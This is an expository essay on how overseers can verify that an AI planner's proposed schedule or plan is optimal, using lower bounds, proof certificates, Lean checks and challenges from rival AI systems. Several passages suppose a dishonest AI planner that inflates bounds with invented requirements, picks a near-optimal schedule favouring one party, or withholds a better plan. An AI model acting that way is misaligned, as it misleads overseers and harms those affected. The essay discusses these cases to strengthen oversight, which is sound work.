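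Solvers can make mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports tests on hundreds of problems. In these tests, this kind of checking showed that Gurobi, the solver ConstraintBench used, had wrongly reported finding the best value nine times, on four of the problems. But the checking typically took nearly six times as long as solving the problem.

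When a plan should minimize some quantity, such as time, a dishonest planner has a reason to exaggerate the lower bound, because a higher bound makes its own plan look closer to the best. If it claims that no schedule can finish in under 10.5 hours, the overseer should ask for the argument and look for a faulty step. The planner could also withhold a good bound, but this would only make its plan look worse.

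The overseer needs to check that the argument uses only real requirements. Suppose the planner's argument assumes that each crew takes a one-hour break. The bound rises to 10 hours and the gap falls from 22% to 10%. But the contractor never asked for breaks, so a schedule without them could still take less than 10 hours.

Leaving out a requirement does not invalidate the bound. If nobody mentions that the plastering must come before the painting, the 9-hour bound still holds, because an extra rule cannot make the best schedule any faster. An incomplete list of requirements can let a bad plan through, but an overseer can still trust a bound based on it if everything on the list is correct.

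### Plans made under uncertainty

So far the contractor has known how long everything takes. Suppose that on another project, the crews can start with either the outdoor work or the indoor work, and they have to choose before they know whether it will rain. Wet and dry days are equally likely, and the finishing times in hours are:

| Start with | Dry day | Wet day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor work | 9 | 15 | 12 |
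| Indoor work | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Whichever is faster that day | 9 | 11 | 10 |

A contractor who could see the future would follow the bottom row and finish in 10 hours on average. Nobody without foresight can beat that average, because a contractor with foresight could always copy their plan. So 10 hours is a lower bound on the average time, and the plan to start indoors has a gap of 10%.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed this into a general method in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. Their method uses an information relaxation, which loosens the requirement that each decision use only what the planner knows at the time. The planner in the easier problem can know everything in advance or just some of it. For example, a shop might know how popular each product is on average, but not how many people will buy it on a given day.

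Jiang, El Shar and Lai (2018), in *Lecture 13*, describe how to estimate the bound by simulation when a problem has too many possible futures to list in a table. The overseer draws a random future, works out the best plan for it with hindsight, repeats this many times and averages the results. *Lecture 13* compares this with the common alternative of testing a planning method on a problem small enough to solve exactly and hoping that it does equally well on the real one. The simulated bound applies to the real problem, but it has some sampling error and depends on having the right probabilities.

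Perfect foresight is often such a large advantage that the bound is weak. In the rain example, starting indoors is already the best anyone can do without a forecast, so the whole 10% gap is the value of knowing the weather. Brown, Smith and Sun address this by penalizing the planner for using information it shouldn't have. The penalties must average zero or less for any planner without that information, so that they don't make its plans look worse.

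For example, suppose we add one hour to the time for starting outdoors on a dry day and subtract one hour on a wet day. The outdoor times become 10 and 14 hours, which still average 12. A contractor who knows the weather now finishes in 10 hours on dry days and 11 on wet ones, so the bound rises to 10.5. With an adjustment of three hours, starting outdoors takes 12 hours in any weather, so knowing the weather doesn't help. The bound rises to 11, which proves that starting indoors is best. An adjustment of five hours lowers the bound to 10.5 again. A badly chosen adjustment therefore weakens the bound but doesn't make it false.

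Choosing the ideal charge requires knowing the value of the best plan, which is what the overseer is trying to find out. In a tutorial, Brown and Smith (2022) recommend using approximate values instead, and suggest comparing what the planner with foresight does with what the real plan does. In one stock-control problem, demand could drop without warning, and the planner with foresight ordered less just before it did. The researchers realised that their ordering rule ignored the risk of a drop, and they improved it.

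Brown and Smith (2025), in *Unit Commitment Without Commitment*, compared ways of running Duke Energy's power stations in the Carolinas with a planner that knew all the demand in advance. They simulated eight days under three versions of the power system, with 250 patterns of demand for each combination. A simplified form of the industry's current method cost 3.9% more on average than the planner with perfect foresight. That gap alone doesn't show whether the method was wasteful or demand was just hard to predict. But a new method, which also couldn't see the future, came within about 0.3% of the planner's cost, so most of the 3.9% was avoidable, at least in the simulations. Real operators may waste less, because they adjust their plans during the day in ways the simplified method doesn't.

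### What a small gap does not show

How small a percentage gap looks depends partly on what the objective includes. The contractor's two-hour gap is 22% of the 9-hour bound. If the planner also counted 91 hours that the crews had already spent on the site, the plan would take 102 hours against a bound of 100, and the gap would be 2%. The contractor could still save up to two hours. An overseer should therefore ask for the gap in hours or dollars as well as the percentage.

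A small gap also doesn't show that the plan resembles the best one, or that it affects the people involved in similar ways. Electricity markets are a well-studied example. Each day, a grid operator decides which generators will run during each hour of the next day, and tries to meet demand at the lowest total cost. The operator has only a few hours, so it usually stops searching once the gap is small enough. Very many schedules may fall within that gap.

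*Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) examined schedules for 17 generators using data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual generators very different profits. A companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997), found that the effect was especially bad for generators whose costs often determine the market price. This wouldn't have mattered much when one company owned all the generators, since its gains and losses would have cancelled out, but in a market with many owners, an arbitrary choice between near-equal schedules determines which owners make money.

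At the time, operators couldn't solve problems of realistic size exactly, so it seemed possible that better solvers would remove the difficulty. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) tested this with data on 276 generators in New England. In a simplified version of the problem, two generators had identical costs and limits, and the best schedule treated them identically. All five schedules the solver found on its way to the best one treated them differently, although each was within 0.005% of the lowest cost.

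Many markets make top-up payments to generators that would otherwise run at a loss. In the simplified problem, these removed nearly all the differences in earnings. They didn't in the full problem, where the solver went through 38 schedules before it reached the best. Four of those schedules show how poorly the gap predicts the effect on generators:

| Schedule | Distance from the best total value | Average change in a generator's earnings, per megawatt-hour |
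|---|---|---|
| 17th | 0.129% | $0.04 |
| 21st | 0.060% | $0.19 |
| 34th | 0.001% | $0.26 |
| 38th | less than 0.000001% | $0.01 |

The 34th schedule is more than a hundred times closer to the best total than the 17th, but it changes generators' earnings more than six times as much. The differences in earnings become very small at the end. Sioshansi and colleagues concluded that only the exact optimum would reliably remove them, and operators didn't have time to find it.

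*Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) compares 100 schedules, all within 0.1% of the lowest cost, for a system of 1,011 generators. The cheapest and most expensive schedules differed by about $28,000 in a total of $29.5 million. Under the usual pricing rule, however, customers paid between $48.2 million and $55.9 million for energy, depending on the schedule. Under a rule that calculates prices without using the chosen schedule, they paid $53.7 million in every case. Some differences between individual generators remained, but they were about as small as the differences in total cost.

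Unlike the solvers in these studies, an AI system might favour one generator's owner. It could then choose whichever of the 100 schedules paid that owner most, and the operator would still see a gap below 0.1%. A smaller permitted gap gives the planner fewer schedules to choose from, but even tiny gaps can allow large transfers, as in the New England results. It is safer to add the missing concern to the requirements, give a rule for choosing between near-equal plans, or stop the choice from affecting who gains, as Eldridge and colleagues did.

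### Bounds for open-ended plans

An overseer can calculate a bound without listing every possible plan. The 9-hour argument uses only one fact about schedules, that they all contain 27 hours of work. To bound how good the result of the three-year battery research programme could be, an overseer would need a similar fact that limits the result of every possible programme, including those nobody has thought of.

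It is easy to find facts that limit something other than the plan's goal. If the company has ten test rigs and each test takes two weeks, no programme can run more than 780 tests in three years. A plan with 700 tests is close to that maximum, but it may be far from producing the cheapest possible battery, which is what the company wants, because 50 well-chosen tests might lead to a cheaper battery than 780 poorly chosen tests.

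A bound on the price itself is harder to find. Suppose the programme aims for a battery that costs $60 per kilowatt-hour, and the ingredients alone cost $30. No programme that uses the same ingredients at the same prices can get below $30, but the target is 100% above that bound, a gap too wide to help much. The bound also fails if another programme would lead to cheaper ingredients, and finding those may be the main reason to do the research. A bound that covered every possible chemistry would have to be lower still, and it isn't clear how anyone would prove it.

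Allowing the planner to see the future doesn't help much either. A planner that knew how every experiment would turn out would skip the failures and go straight to the battery that works, so the bound would be the cost of a programme with almost no research in it. To correct for this, the overseer would have to penalise the planner for what it learned without doing the experiments. Setting a good penalty requires knowing roughly how much each result is worth, which the company doesn't know yet.

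An AI system could still write a formal version of the problem and prove a bound for it. *RPX* (2026) describes a method for checking optimization models that AI agents have rewritten. The method can certify how the new model relates to the old one, but someone has to check separately that the model matches the original plain-language request. If the formal version of the battery problem includes only lithium batteries, a sodium battery could beat the bound even if the proof is correct.

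## Proving that no better plan exists

The contractor has an 11-hour schedule and a 9-hour bound, so a better schedule could save at most two hours. To prove that a schedule is the best available, someone has to find shorter schedules or raise the bound until the two numbers match, and averaging isn't always enough. Suppose the seven jobs took 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3 hours instead. They still total 27 hours, so the averaging bound is still 9, but the best schedule the planner finds takes 10. One crew does two 5-hour jobs, another does a 5 and a 3, and the last does three 3s.

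To finish in 9 hours, every crew would have to work for exactly 9 hours. At least one crew has a 5-hour job, and no combination of 3-hour and 5-hour jobs fills its other four hours. Since every job takes a whole number of hours, the next possible finishing time is 10 hours, so the 10-hour schedule is the best available.

An overseer can check that argument in a minute, but finding it required noticing something about these particular numbers. The argument doesn't work for the original list, which includes 4-hour jobs. A planner that has to justify many different plans needs a kind of proof it can write routinely.

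### A certificate for a map with four places

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) describe such a proof for classical planning in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*. Classical planning covers tasks like Blocksworld, where known actions lead from a starting state to a goal.

Suppose a van has to get from a depot to a building site. The drive between the depot and a bridge takes 20 minutes in either direction, and the drive from the bridge to the site takes 40. The van can also drive from the depot to a ferry in 30 minutes and get from there to the site in another 50. The planner returns the bridge route, which takes 60 minutes, and reports that no route is faster.

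The overseer can't check every route, because the van could go back and forth between the depot and the bridge any number of times. Instead, the planner gives the overseer the earliest time the van could be at each place: minute 0 for the depot, 20 for the bridge, 10 for the ferry and 60 for the site. The overseer doesn't have to trust these numbers.

First, the van starts at the depot at minute 0, which the list allows. Next, the overseer takes each move in turn, assumes that the van sets off at the earliest time on the list, and checks that it doesn't arrive before the time listed for its destination:

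| Move | Earliest arrival | Listed time at destination |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| Bridge to depot | 20 + 20 = 40 | 0 |
| Depot to ferry | 0 + 30 = 30 | 10 |
| Bridge to site | 20 + 40 = 60 | 60 |
| Ferry to site | 10 + 50 = 60 | 60 |

Finally, the list doesn't allow the van to be at the site before minute 60. Since the van starts within the list and no move takes it outside the list, no route can reach the site in less than an hour, however many moves it has.

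In symbols, let L(s) be the listed time for state s and let B be the cost that the planner says nobody can beat. The overseer checks that

- L(start) ≤ 0
- L(t) ≤ L(s) + k for every action that leads from s to t at cost k
- L(goal) ≥ B.

The time for the ferry is wrong, since the van can't get there before minute 30. The proof still works, because the list has to cover every combination of place and time that can occur but may also include impossible ones.

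A dishonest planner can't exploit this freedom. If it proposes the 80-minute ferry route and claims that nothing is faster, it would need to list at least 80 for the site, and therefore at least 40 for the bridge and at least 20 for the depot. But the van is at the depot at minute 0, so any list it writes will fail one of the checks.

### Certificates for larger tasks

A list of every state soon becomes too long, because a task with thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of thirty parcels has arrived, can have more than a billion states. Dold and colleagues therefore describe the allowed combinations with inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. A single inequality can cover millions of states. The certificate also includes a written proof for each of the three checks, built from simple steps such as adding two inequalities or dividing one by a whole number and rounding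 up.

The overseer needs two programs. A plan validator such as VAL confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost. A separate verifier receives the original task, that cost and the certificate. It confirms that the inequalities describe the original task, so the planner can't substitute an easier one, and then checks each step of the proofs.

Dold and colleagues show how to produce these certificates with A*, a common search method. A* records the lowest-cost path it has found to each state and estimates the remaining cost, never overestimating it. It can ignore a state if the cost so far plus the estimate is at least the cost of the finished plan. The ferry's listed time of 10 minutes comes from this kind of reasoning. The site is 50 minutes from the ferry, so the van would have to leave the ferry before minute 10 to arrive in under an hour.

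Some estimates come from exactly solving a relaxation, a smaller task that ignores some of the facts. The planner must then prove that the estimate is never too high and include the proof in the certificate. A bug in the planner may make its certificate fail, but it can't make a false proof pass, because the verifier relies only on the rules for each step.

Dold and colleagues judge their certificates by five properties from earlier work by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson:

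| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Soundness | If the verifier accepts a certificate, the plan really is optimal |
| Completeness | Every optimal plan has a certificate |
| Efficient generation | Producing certificates doesn't slow the planner down too much |
| Efficient verification | Checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task and certificate |
| Generality | Many kinds of planner can produce the certificates |

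The paper proves that its certificates are sound and complete and can be verified efficiently. For A* with two kinds of estimate, it also argues that writing the certificate takes at most a fixed multiple of the planner's normal running time. The approach's generality remains a conjecture.

Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but not that it is short, and "efficient verification" allows the checking time to grow with the certificate's length. A planner that needs ten years to find the best plan could take twenty years to find and certify it, and still count as efficient.

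The same method can prove that a task is impossible, which a plan validator can't do. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) uses certificates to show that a list contains every plan up to a chosen cost. The method changes the task to rule out the listed plans, then certifies that every remaining plan has a higher cost. For the van, the list of routes that take up to 80 minutes contains only the bridge route and the ferry route.

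A complete list of near-best plans could help with the electricity markets, where schedules of almost equal cost led to very different payments to the generators' owners. The operator could choose from the list, and the planner couldn't influence the choice by leaving some plans out. But the list may be enormous. Katz and colleagues can shorten it by treating plans that perform the same actions in a different order as one plan, or by leaving out plans that return to an earlier state.

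### A walk to 81,998 bars

Proving that no better plan exists can take much longer than finding the plan. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* describes the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes just over 178 days. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, William Cook, a mathematician at Waterloo, sent the walking times to Keld Helsgaun, an expert in finding good tours, on 10 December 2024. Within an hour of receiving them, Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds. About two months later, the team proved that no shorter tour exists. The tour from the first hour was only 0.09% longer than the shortest possible, a difference of 3 hours and 50 minutes on a walk of nearly six months.

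To prove that no shorter tour exists, the team started with a relaxation that allows fractions of a link, as in the bound for the tour of the stars. The links at each bar had to add up to two, and the links leaving any group of bars had to add up to at least two, so that the tour couldn't break into separate loops. The team then raised the lower bound by adding more rules that every real tour satisfies.

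When adding rules wasn't enough, they split the problem. Every tour either uses a particular link or doesn't, so they could calculate a separate bound for each case. If the bound showed that a case contained no better tour, they discarded it. Otherwise, they split it again. This method, called branch and bound, needed 2,121 subproblems to cover all the possible tours.

The computing time was equivalent to one processor core running for about 44 years. The project's earlier tours show how hard it is to predict the cost of a proof:

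| Tour | Stops | Subproblems | Processor time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| Japanese shops | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| Korean bars | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean tour has the most stops, but its proof took less than a fifth as much processor time as the proof for the UK tour. The team had changed its methods to keep the number of subproblems down, for example by testing 16 ways to split each problem before choosing one. Cook wonders whether the new methods worked well on this map only by luck, but the team couldn't run enough trials to find out.

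Helsgaun's tour helped with the proof, because a good tour lets the program discard cases sooner. But the proof didn't improve the tour, as had also been true with the Japanese shops, so somebody who only wanted to walk the route would have gained nothing by waiting for the proof.

### When there is no short proof

The Korean proof was much shorter than a list of every tour, but unless NP = coNP, some optimal plans have no short proof that they are optimal. A more capable planner may find a proof that everyone else has missed, but this limit still applies to it.

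An overseer might hope to avoid the problem by showing that a task is easy. For example, one fast search method keeps a state only if it is the first one reached in which some combination of at most k facts is true. This method always finds a best plan if a number called the task's width is at most k. Proving that the width is at most k would therefore prove that the method's plan is optimal.

Unfortunately, low width can be just as hard to prove. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (Nguyen, 2026) considers an overseer who already has the only optimal plan. For any fixed k, some tasks have a width of at most k but no short proof of it, unless NP = coNP. Even a rough estimate is hard, because telling a width of 1 from a width proportional to the number of facts is NP-hard. This is true even when every state the planner can reach lies on a route at most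 one action longer than the best. A short task description can allow exponentially many of these near-optimal routes, and a proof has to account for all of them.

### Limits on approximate bounds

If an exact proof is not feasible, the overseer can settle for a bound close to the best value. A result from October 2026 shows that even this approach has a limit for many problems.

Suppose a contractor has to divide workers between two sites and wants to separate as many pairs who quarrel as possible. Computer scientists call this problem Max-Cut. If three workers all quarrel with each other, at least two must share a site, so the best division separates two of the three pairs.

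The standard bound comes from a semidefinite programming relaxation. Two workers at positions u and v score (u − v)²/4 as a pair. With the sites at +1 and −1, a pair scores 1 if separated and 0 if at the same site. The relaxation lets each worker be an arrow of length 1 pointing in any direction, rather than requiring a position of +1 or −1. The three workers can then point 120 degrees apart, so that each pair scores 0.75. The total is 2.25, a valid upper limit on the true answer of 2.

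Goemans and Williamson turned the arrows back into a real division by cutting the space in half at random and sending the workers on one side to one site and the rest to the other. A pair of arrows at an angle of θ degrees adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the bound, and the cut separates the pair with probability θ/180. That probability is always at least 0.878 times what the pair adds to the bound, and the ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees. On average, the division therefore separates at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the bound. Minzer (2021) notes in *Topics in Combinatorics* that the previous method guaranteed only half of the optimum. According to Princeton University lecture notes, linear programming can't guarantee a bound within a factor of two of the best value unless the program is enormous.

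If the upper bound is 1,000 pairs, the best division separates between 878 and 1,000. If the planner's division separates 878 pairs, it could be the best available, or another division could separate up to 122 more. The overseer would prefer a method that always gives a narrower range.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no fast method can do this unless P = NP. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, you can easily find one by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that it's NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every solution breaks nearly all of them.

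OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, reported that the release also contained direct proofs for Max-Cut and for other problems where the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

For several problems, the known limit on fast methods is now much stricter. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives the earlier limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover. An example of vertex cover is placing as few guards as possible so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. *Hermite Brings a Laptop* (2026) gives both the earlier and the stricter limit for a clustering problem. The stricter limit depended on the conjecture when the paper appeared in September.

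| Problem | Closest ratio that earlier proofs left open | Closest ratio left open now | Gap that a best plan may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.941 | 0.878 | 12% |
| Clustering | 0.988 | 0.802 | 20% |
| Vertex cover | 1.41 | 2 | 100% |

An overseer may be unable to confirm that a plan is the best possible, even when it is. For vertex cover, a plan with 100 guards might be the best possible even though the bound shows only that any plan needs at least 50. Unless P = NP, no fast method of calculating bounds can always close the gap between the bound and the best plan.

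A more capable planner can't always fix this by supplying the bound itself, unless NP equals coNP. If it could always attach a short proof that no division separates over 5% more quarrelling pairs than its own, those proofs would be precise enough to settle the NP-hard cases of Max-Cut. Every "no" answer to a question in NP would then have a short proof, which is what NP = coNP means.

All these limits are on guarantees that hold for every possible case, and a particular plan can have a much better bound. The limits also don't apply to every problem. With three crews, for example, known methods can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest schedule in a reasonable time.

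NP-hardness also doesn't determine exactly how slow a search must be. In October, a faster algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, but it probably won't help in practice. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that it will never beat the method that current solvers use for logic problems. He also asks what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. One answer is that every optimal schedule would have a short proof that no better one exists.

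### Proofs written by AI systems

When a proof exists but is hard to find, AI systems have made finding it considerably easier. OpenAI's October release contained 372 major results, and some, including the Unique Games proof, came with Lean versions. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, but he was already fairly sure of the Unique Games proof and cited its Lean certificate.

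An overseer could use a proof of optimality in the same way. Lean checks every step against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or on anyone understanding the argument. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, but this doesn't affect the Lean proof.

The first proof an AI system finds may be more complicated than necessary. After OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs. According to Computational Complexity, they aimed for simplicity rather than the strongest result. If a planner's certificate is too long to check, the overseer can reasonably ask for a shorter one, although one may not exist.

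Some of the AI results from 2026 are proofs of limits on how good any solution can be. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill a space with many dimensions, and bounds on the size of codes whose messages must all differ from each other by a minimum amount. According to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the sphere bound was the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit. These bounds are universal claims, like the claim that no schedule takes less than 9 hours, but they don't show that any known sphere arrangement or code is the best.

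AI systems have also proved that something better exists without producing it. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of OpenAI's October release, describes a proof that computers can multiply large matrices faster than any previously known method allows, but the proof doesn't give an algorithm. An overseer could learn from a similar proof that a plan isn't the best, but still not have a better one.

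An overseer also cannot assume that an AI system will find a proof whenever one exists. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October release. Those were major research problems, so the success rate for ordinary schedules may be far higher. Still, a failed search for a proof is only weak evidence that a better plan exists.

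### What the proof is about

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement is the one people care about. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's August results, for which a mathematician still had to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

It can be easy to miss that a Lean proof covers less than the paper's main result. Xie looked at 38 of the problems in the October release and classed 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result, although the one for the Mahler conjecture covers only the symmetric case. Another five had Lean proofs only of companion results. According to Computational Complexity, the Lean version of the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis proves a slightly weaker running time than the paper does. An overseer who hears that Lean has checked a proof should ask exactly what it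 proves.

This is relatively easy for a mathematical problem that experts have stated precisely and studied for decades. It is harder for a warehouse or a hospital ward, because the formal model may contain thousands of facts, some of which change every week, and perhaps no person has read all of it.

The Korean tour is the shortest according to walking times from the Open Source Routing Machine, a route-planning program. The proof is exact to the second, but the times are estimates. The best tour is faster than Helsgaun's first tour by less than a fifth of a second per stop, averaged over 81,998 stops. If everyone walks 10% slower than the program assumes, the best tour stays the same. But if the program underestimates walking times on hills and overestimates them on city streets, Helsgaun's first tour might well be faster in practice.

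A bound can be false if the model leaves out a real option, as with the sodium battery, though it stays valid if the model leaves out a requirement. If the van's model omits a 45-minute track straight from the depot to the site, the certificate still passes every check, but the claim about the real world is false. The overseer should therefore make sure that the model allows everything that is really possible and rates no option as worse than it is. Including a few impossible options is safer than leaving out real ones, since it can only weaken the bound.

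A simple way to test the model is to compare it with past records. If the depot's log shows that a driver once reached the site in 50 minutes, the overseer knows that the model lacks a road or overstates a driving time, even if Lean has checked every line of the proof.

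## Asking other AI systems for a better plan

Finding one better plan disproves the claim that a plan is the best available. An overseer who can't prove whether a plan is the best can therefore give another AI system the same job and ask it for a better plan.

Suppose the contractor does this with the original 11-hour schedule. The rival receives the list of jobs, the requirements and the time to beat. It proposes that two crews each do a 5-hour job and a 4-hour job, while the third crew does all three 3-hour jobs. The overseer runs the usual tests and finds that every job appears once and every crew works 9 hours, so the 11-hour schedule wasn't the best.

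Here the rival proposal also ends the search, because it matches the 9-hour bound and is therefore the best schedule available.

Five of the seven jobs change crews between the two schedules, so nobody would find the new one by moving a single job. This is a reason to give the rival only the time to beat, not the plan. A rival that sees the 11-hour schedule may only adjust it and keep whatever mistake the planner made at the start.

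Rivals often fail, though, and a failure is harder to interpret. When the jobs took 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3 hours, the averaging bound was 9 hours but the best schedule took 10, so no rival could beat 10. An overseer who hadn't thought of the argument about 5-hour jobs couldn't tell from the failures alone whether no better schedule existed or the rivals were too incompetent to find one.

### What a failed challenge shows

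How much a failure should reassure the overseer depends on how likely the rival was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the challenge, that a better plan exists, and let s be the probability that the rival would find one if it did. If the rival fails, Bayes' rule gives

probability that a better plan exists = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

If p is 0.5 and s is 0.6, this comes to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29. Suppose the overseer then asks a second rival, which has a 60% chance of finding a better plan if one exists, whether or not the first rival missed it. If the second rival also fails, the probability drops to 0.14. But if the second rival always misses the plans that the first one misses, it was certain to fail, and the probability stays at 0.29.

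Rivals can also fail together without sharing any blind spots, because some better plans are simply harder to find. Suppose that when a better plan exists, half the time it is so easy that every rival finds it, and half the time each rival has only a 20% chance. The average is still 60%. One failure rules out the easy cases, however, so later rivals face only the hard ones:

| Failed challenges | Independent rivals | Same blind spots | Easy and hard cases |
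|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A starting probability of one half is realistic for some planners. In ConstraintBench, about 53% of the GPT-5.2-pro plans that met every requirement fell more than 0.1% short of the best value. This share varied widely between kinds of problem, so it helps to look up the record for the kind at hand.

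The overseer can estimate s by giving the rival old tasks whose best value a solver has proved, setting a beatable time or cost for each, and counting how often the rival beats it. The estimate will probably be too high, because problems that a solver can finish tend to be easier than the ones where the overseer needs a rival. The estimate is also of little use if the rival had a day for each old task but gets ten minutes for the real one.

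### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before they had AI systems. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority's output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

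In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They requested 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed 200 initial tests. They then ran these programs on a million more tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

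Much of the overlap came from one geometry problem. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

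Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the failures by single programs came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Two sound programs can outvote a bad one. Voting can't fix a mistake that most of the programs share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Multiple-choice tests show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. An overseer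 would naturally ask the most capable rival systems for a better plan, but those systems tend to make more similar mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of this may have been luck, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. The result still suggests why asking other systems for a better plan can work where a vote fails. Nothing marks out the one model that has the right answer to a legal question, but a model that finds a 9-hour schedule can show it, even if fourteen others found nothing.

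A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is making the same mistake as other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was very small.

For open-ended plans, such as the battery research programme, it matters more whether different AI systems suggest different ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models scientific papers and asked them for new hypotheses. By a measure that counts similar texts as partial repeats, ten materials science hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. In biology the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Bisht and colleagues worry that a battery researcher who consulted several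 models would get the same well-known materials from all of them, though they didn't test that case.

Agents doing longer research tasks also repeat themselves. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas covered 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same area, and that switching to a different model closed only about a third of the gap. In *ResearchGym* (2026), more than 20 attempts at one machine-learning task had different names but followed the same template.

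Some of these similarity figures probably overstate the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 when different models answered the same open-ended requests, where 1 means identical. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Bisht and colleagues measured similarity in much the same way, so their counts of distinct ideas may be too low. Their comparison between one model and ten is more reliable because it uses the same measure for both.

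Changing models helps a little. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

How the overseer asks may matter as much as which model gets the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons in the answers, 26 appeared only when a model listed several metaphors. So an overseer should ask each rival for several different plans. The overseer can also rule out the plan already proposed. If the contractor asks for a schedule in which no 5-hour job shares a crew with a 3-hour job, the rival can't return the 11-hour schedule but can still find the 9-hour one.

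### Planners with their own interests

A rival that finds a better plan might not offer it. Suppose that each planner works for a firm that supplies the contractor with equipment by the hour, so the firm earns more from slower schedules. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, study this kind of situation. Each planner has a fixed set of plans and proposes one, and the overseer picks whichever proposal serves the overseer best. The winning planner gets whatever its plan is worth to it, and the others get nothing. Here are two planners with different options:

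| Schedule | Worth to planner A | Worth to planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | $100 | Not available |
| 10 hours | $200 | $150 |
| 11 hours | $500 | $400 |

If A were the only planner, it would propose the 11-hour schedule. Suppose instead that the planners know each other's options and the overseer has announced that A wins any tie. If A proposed 11 hours, B could win with 10, so A proposes 10 hours and earns $200. The contractor gets a schedule as good as B's best option, though not the 9-hour one.

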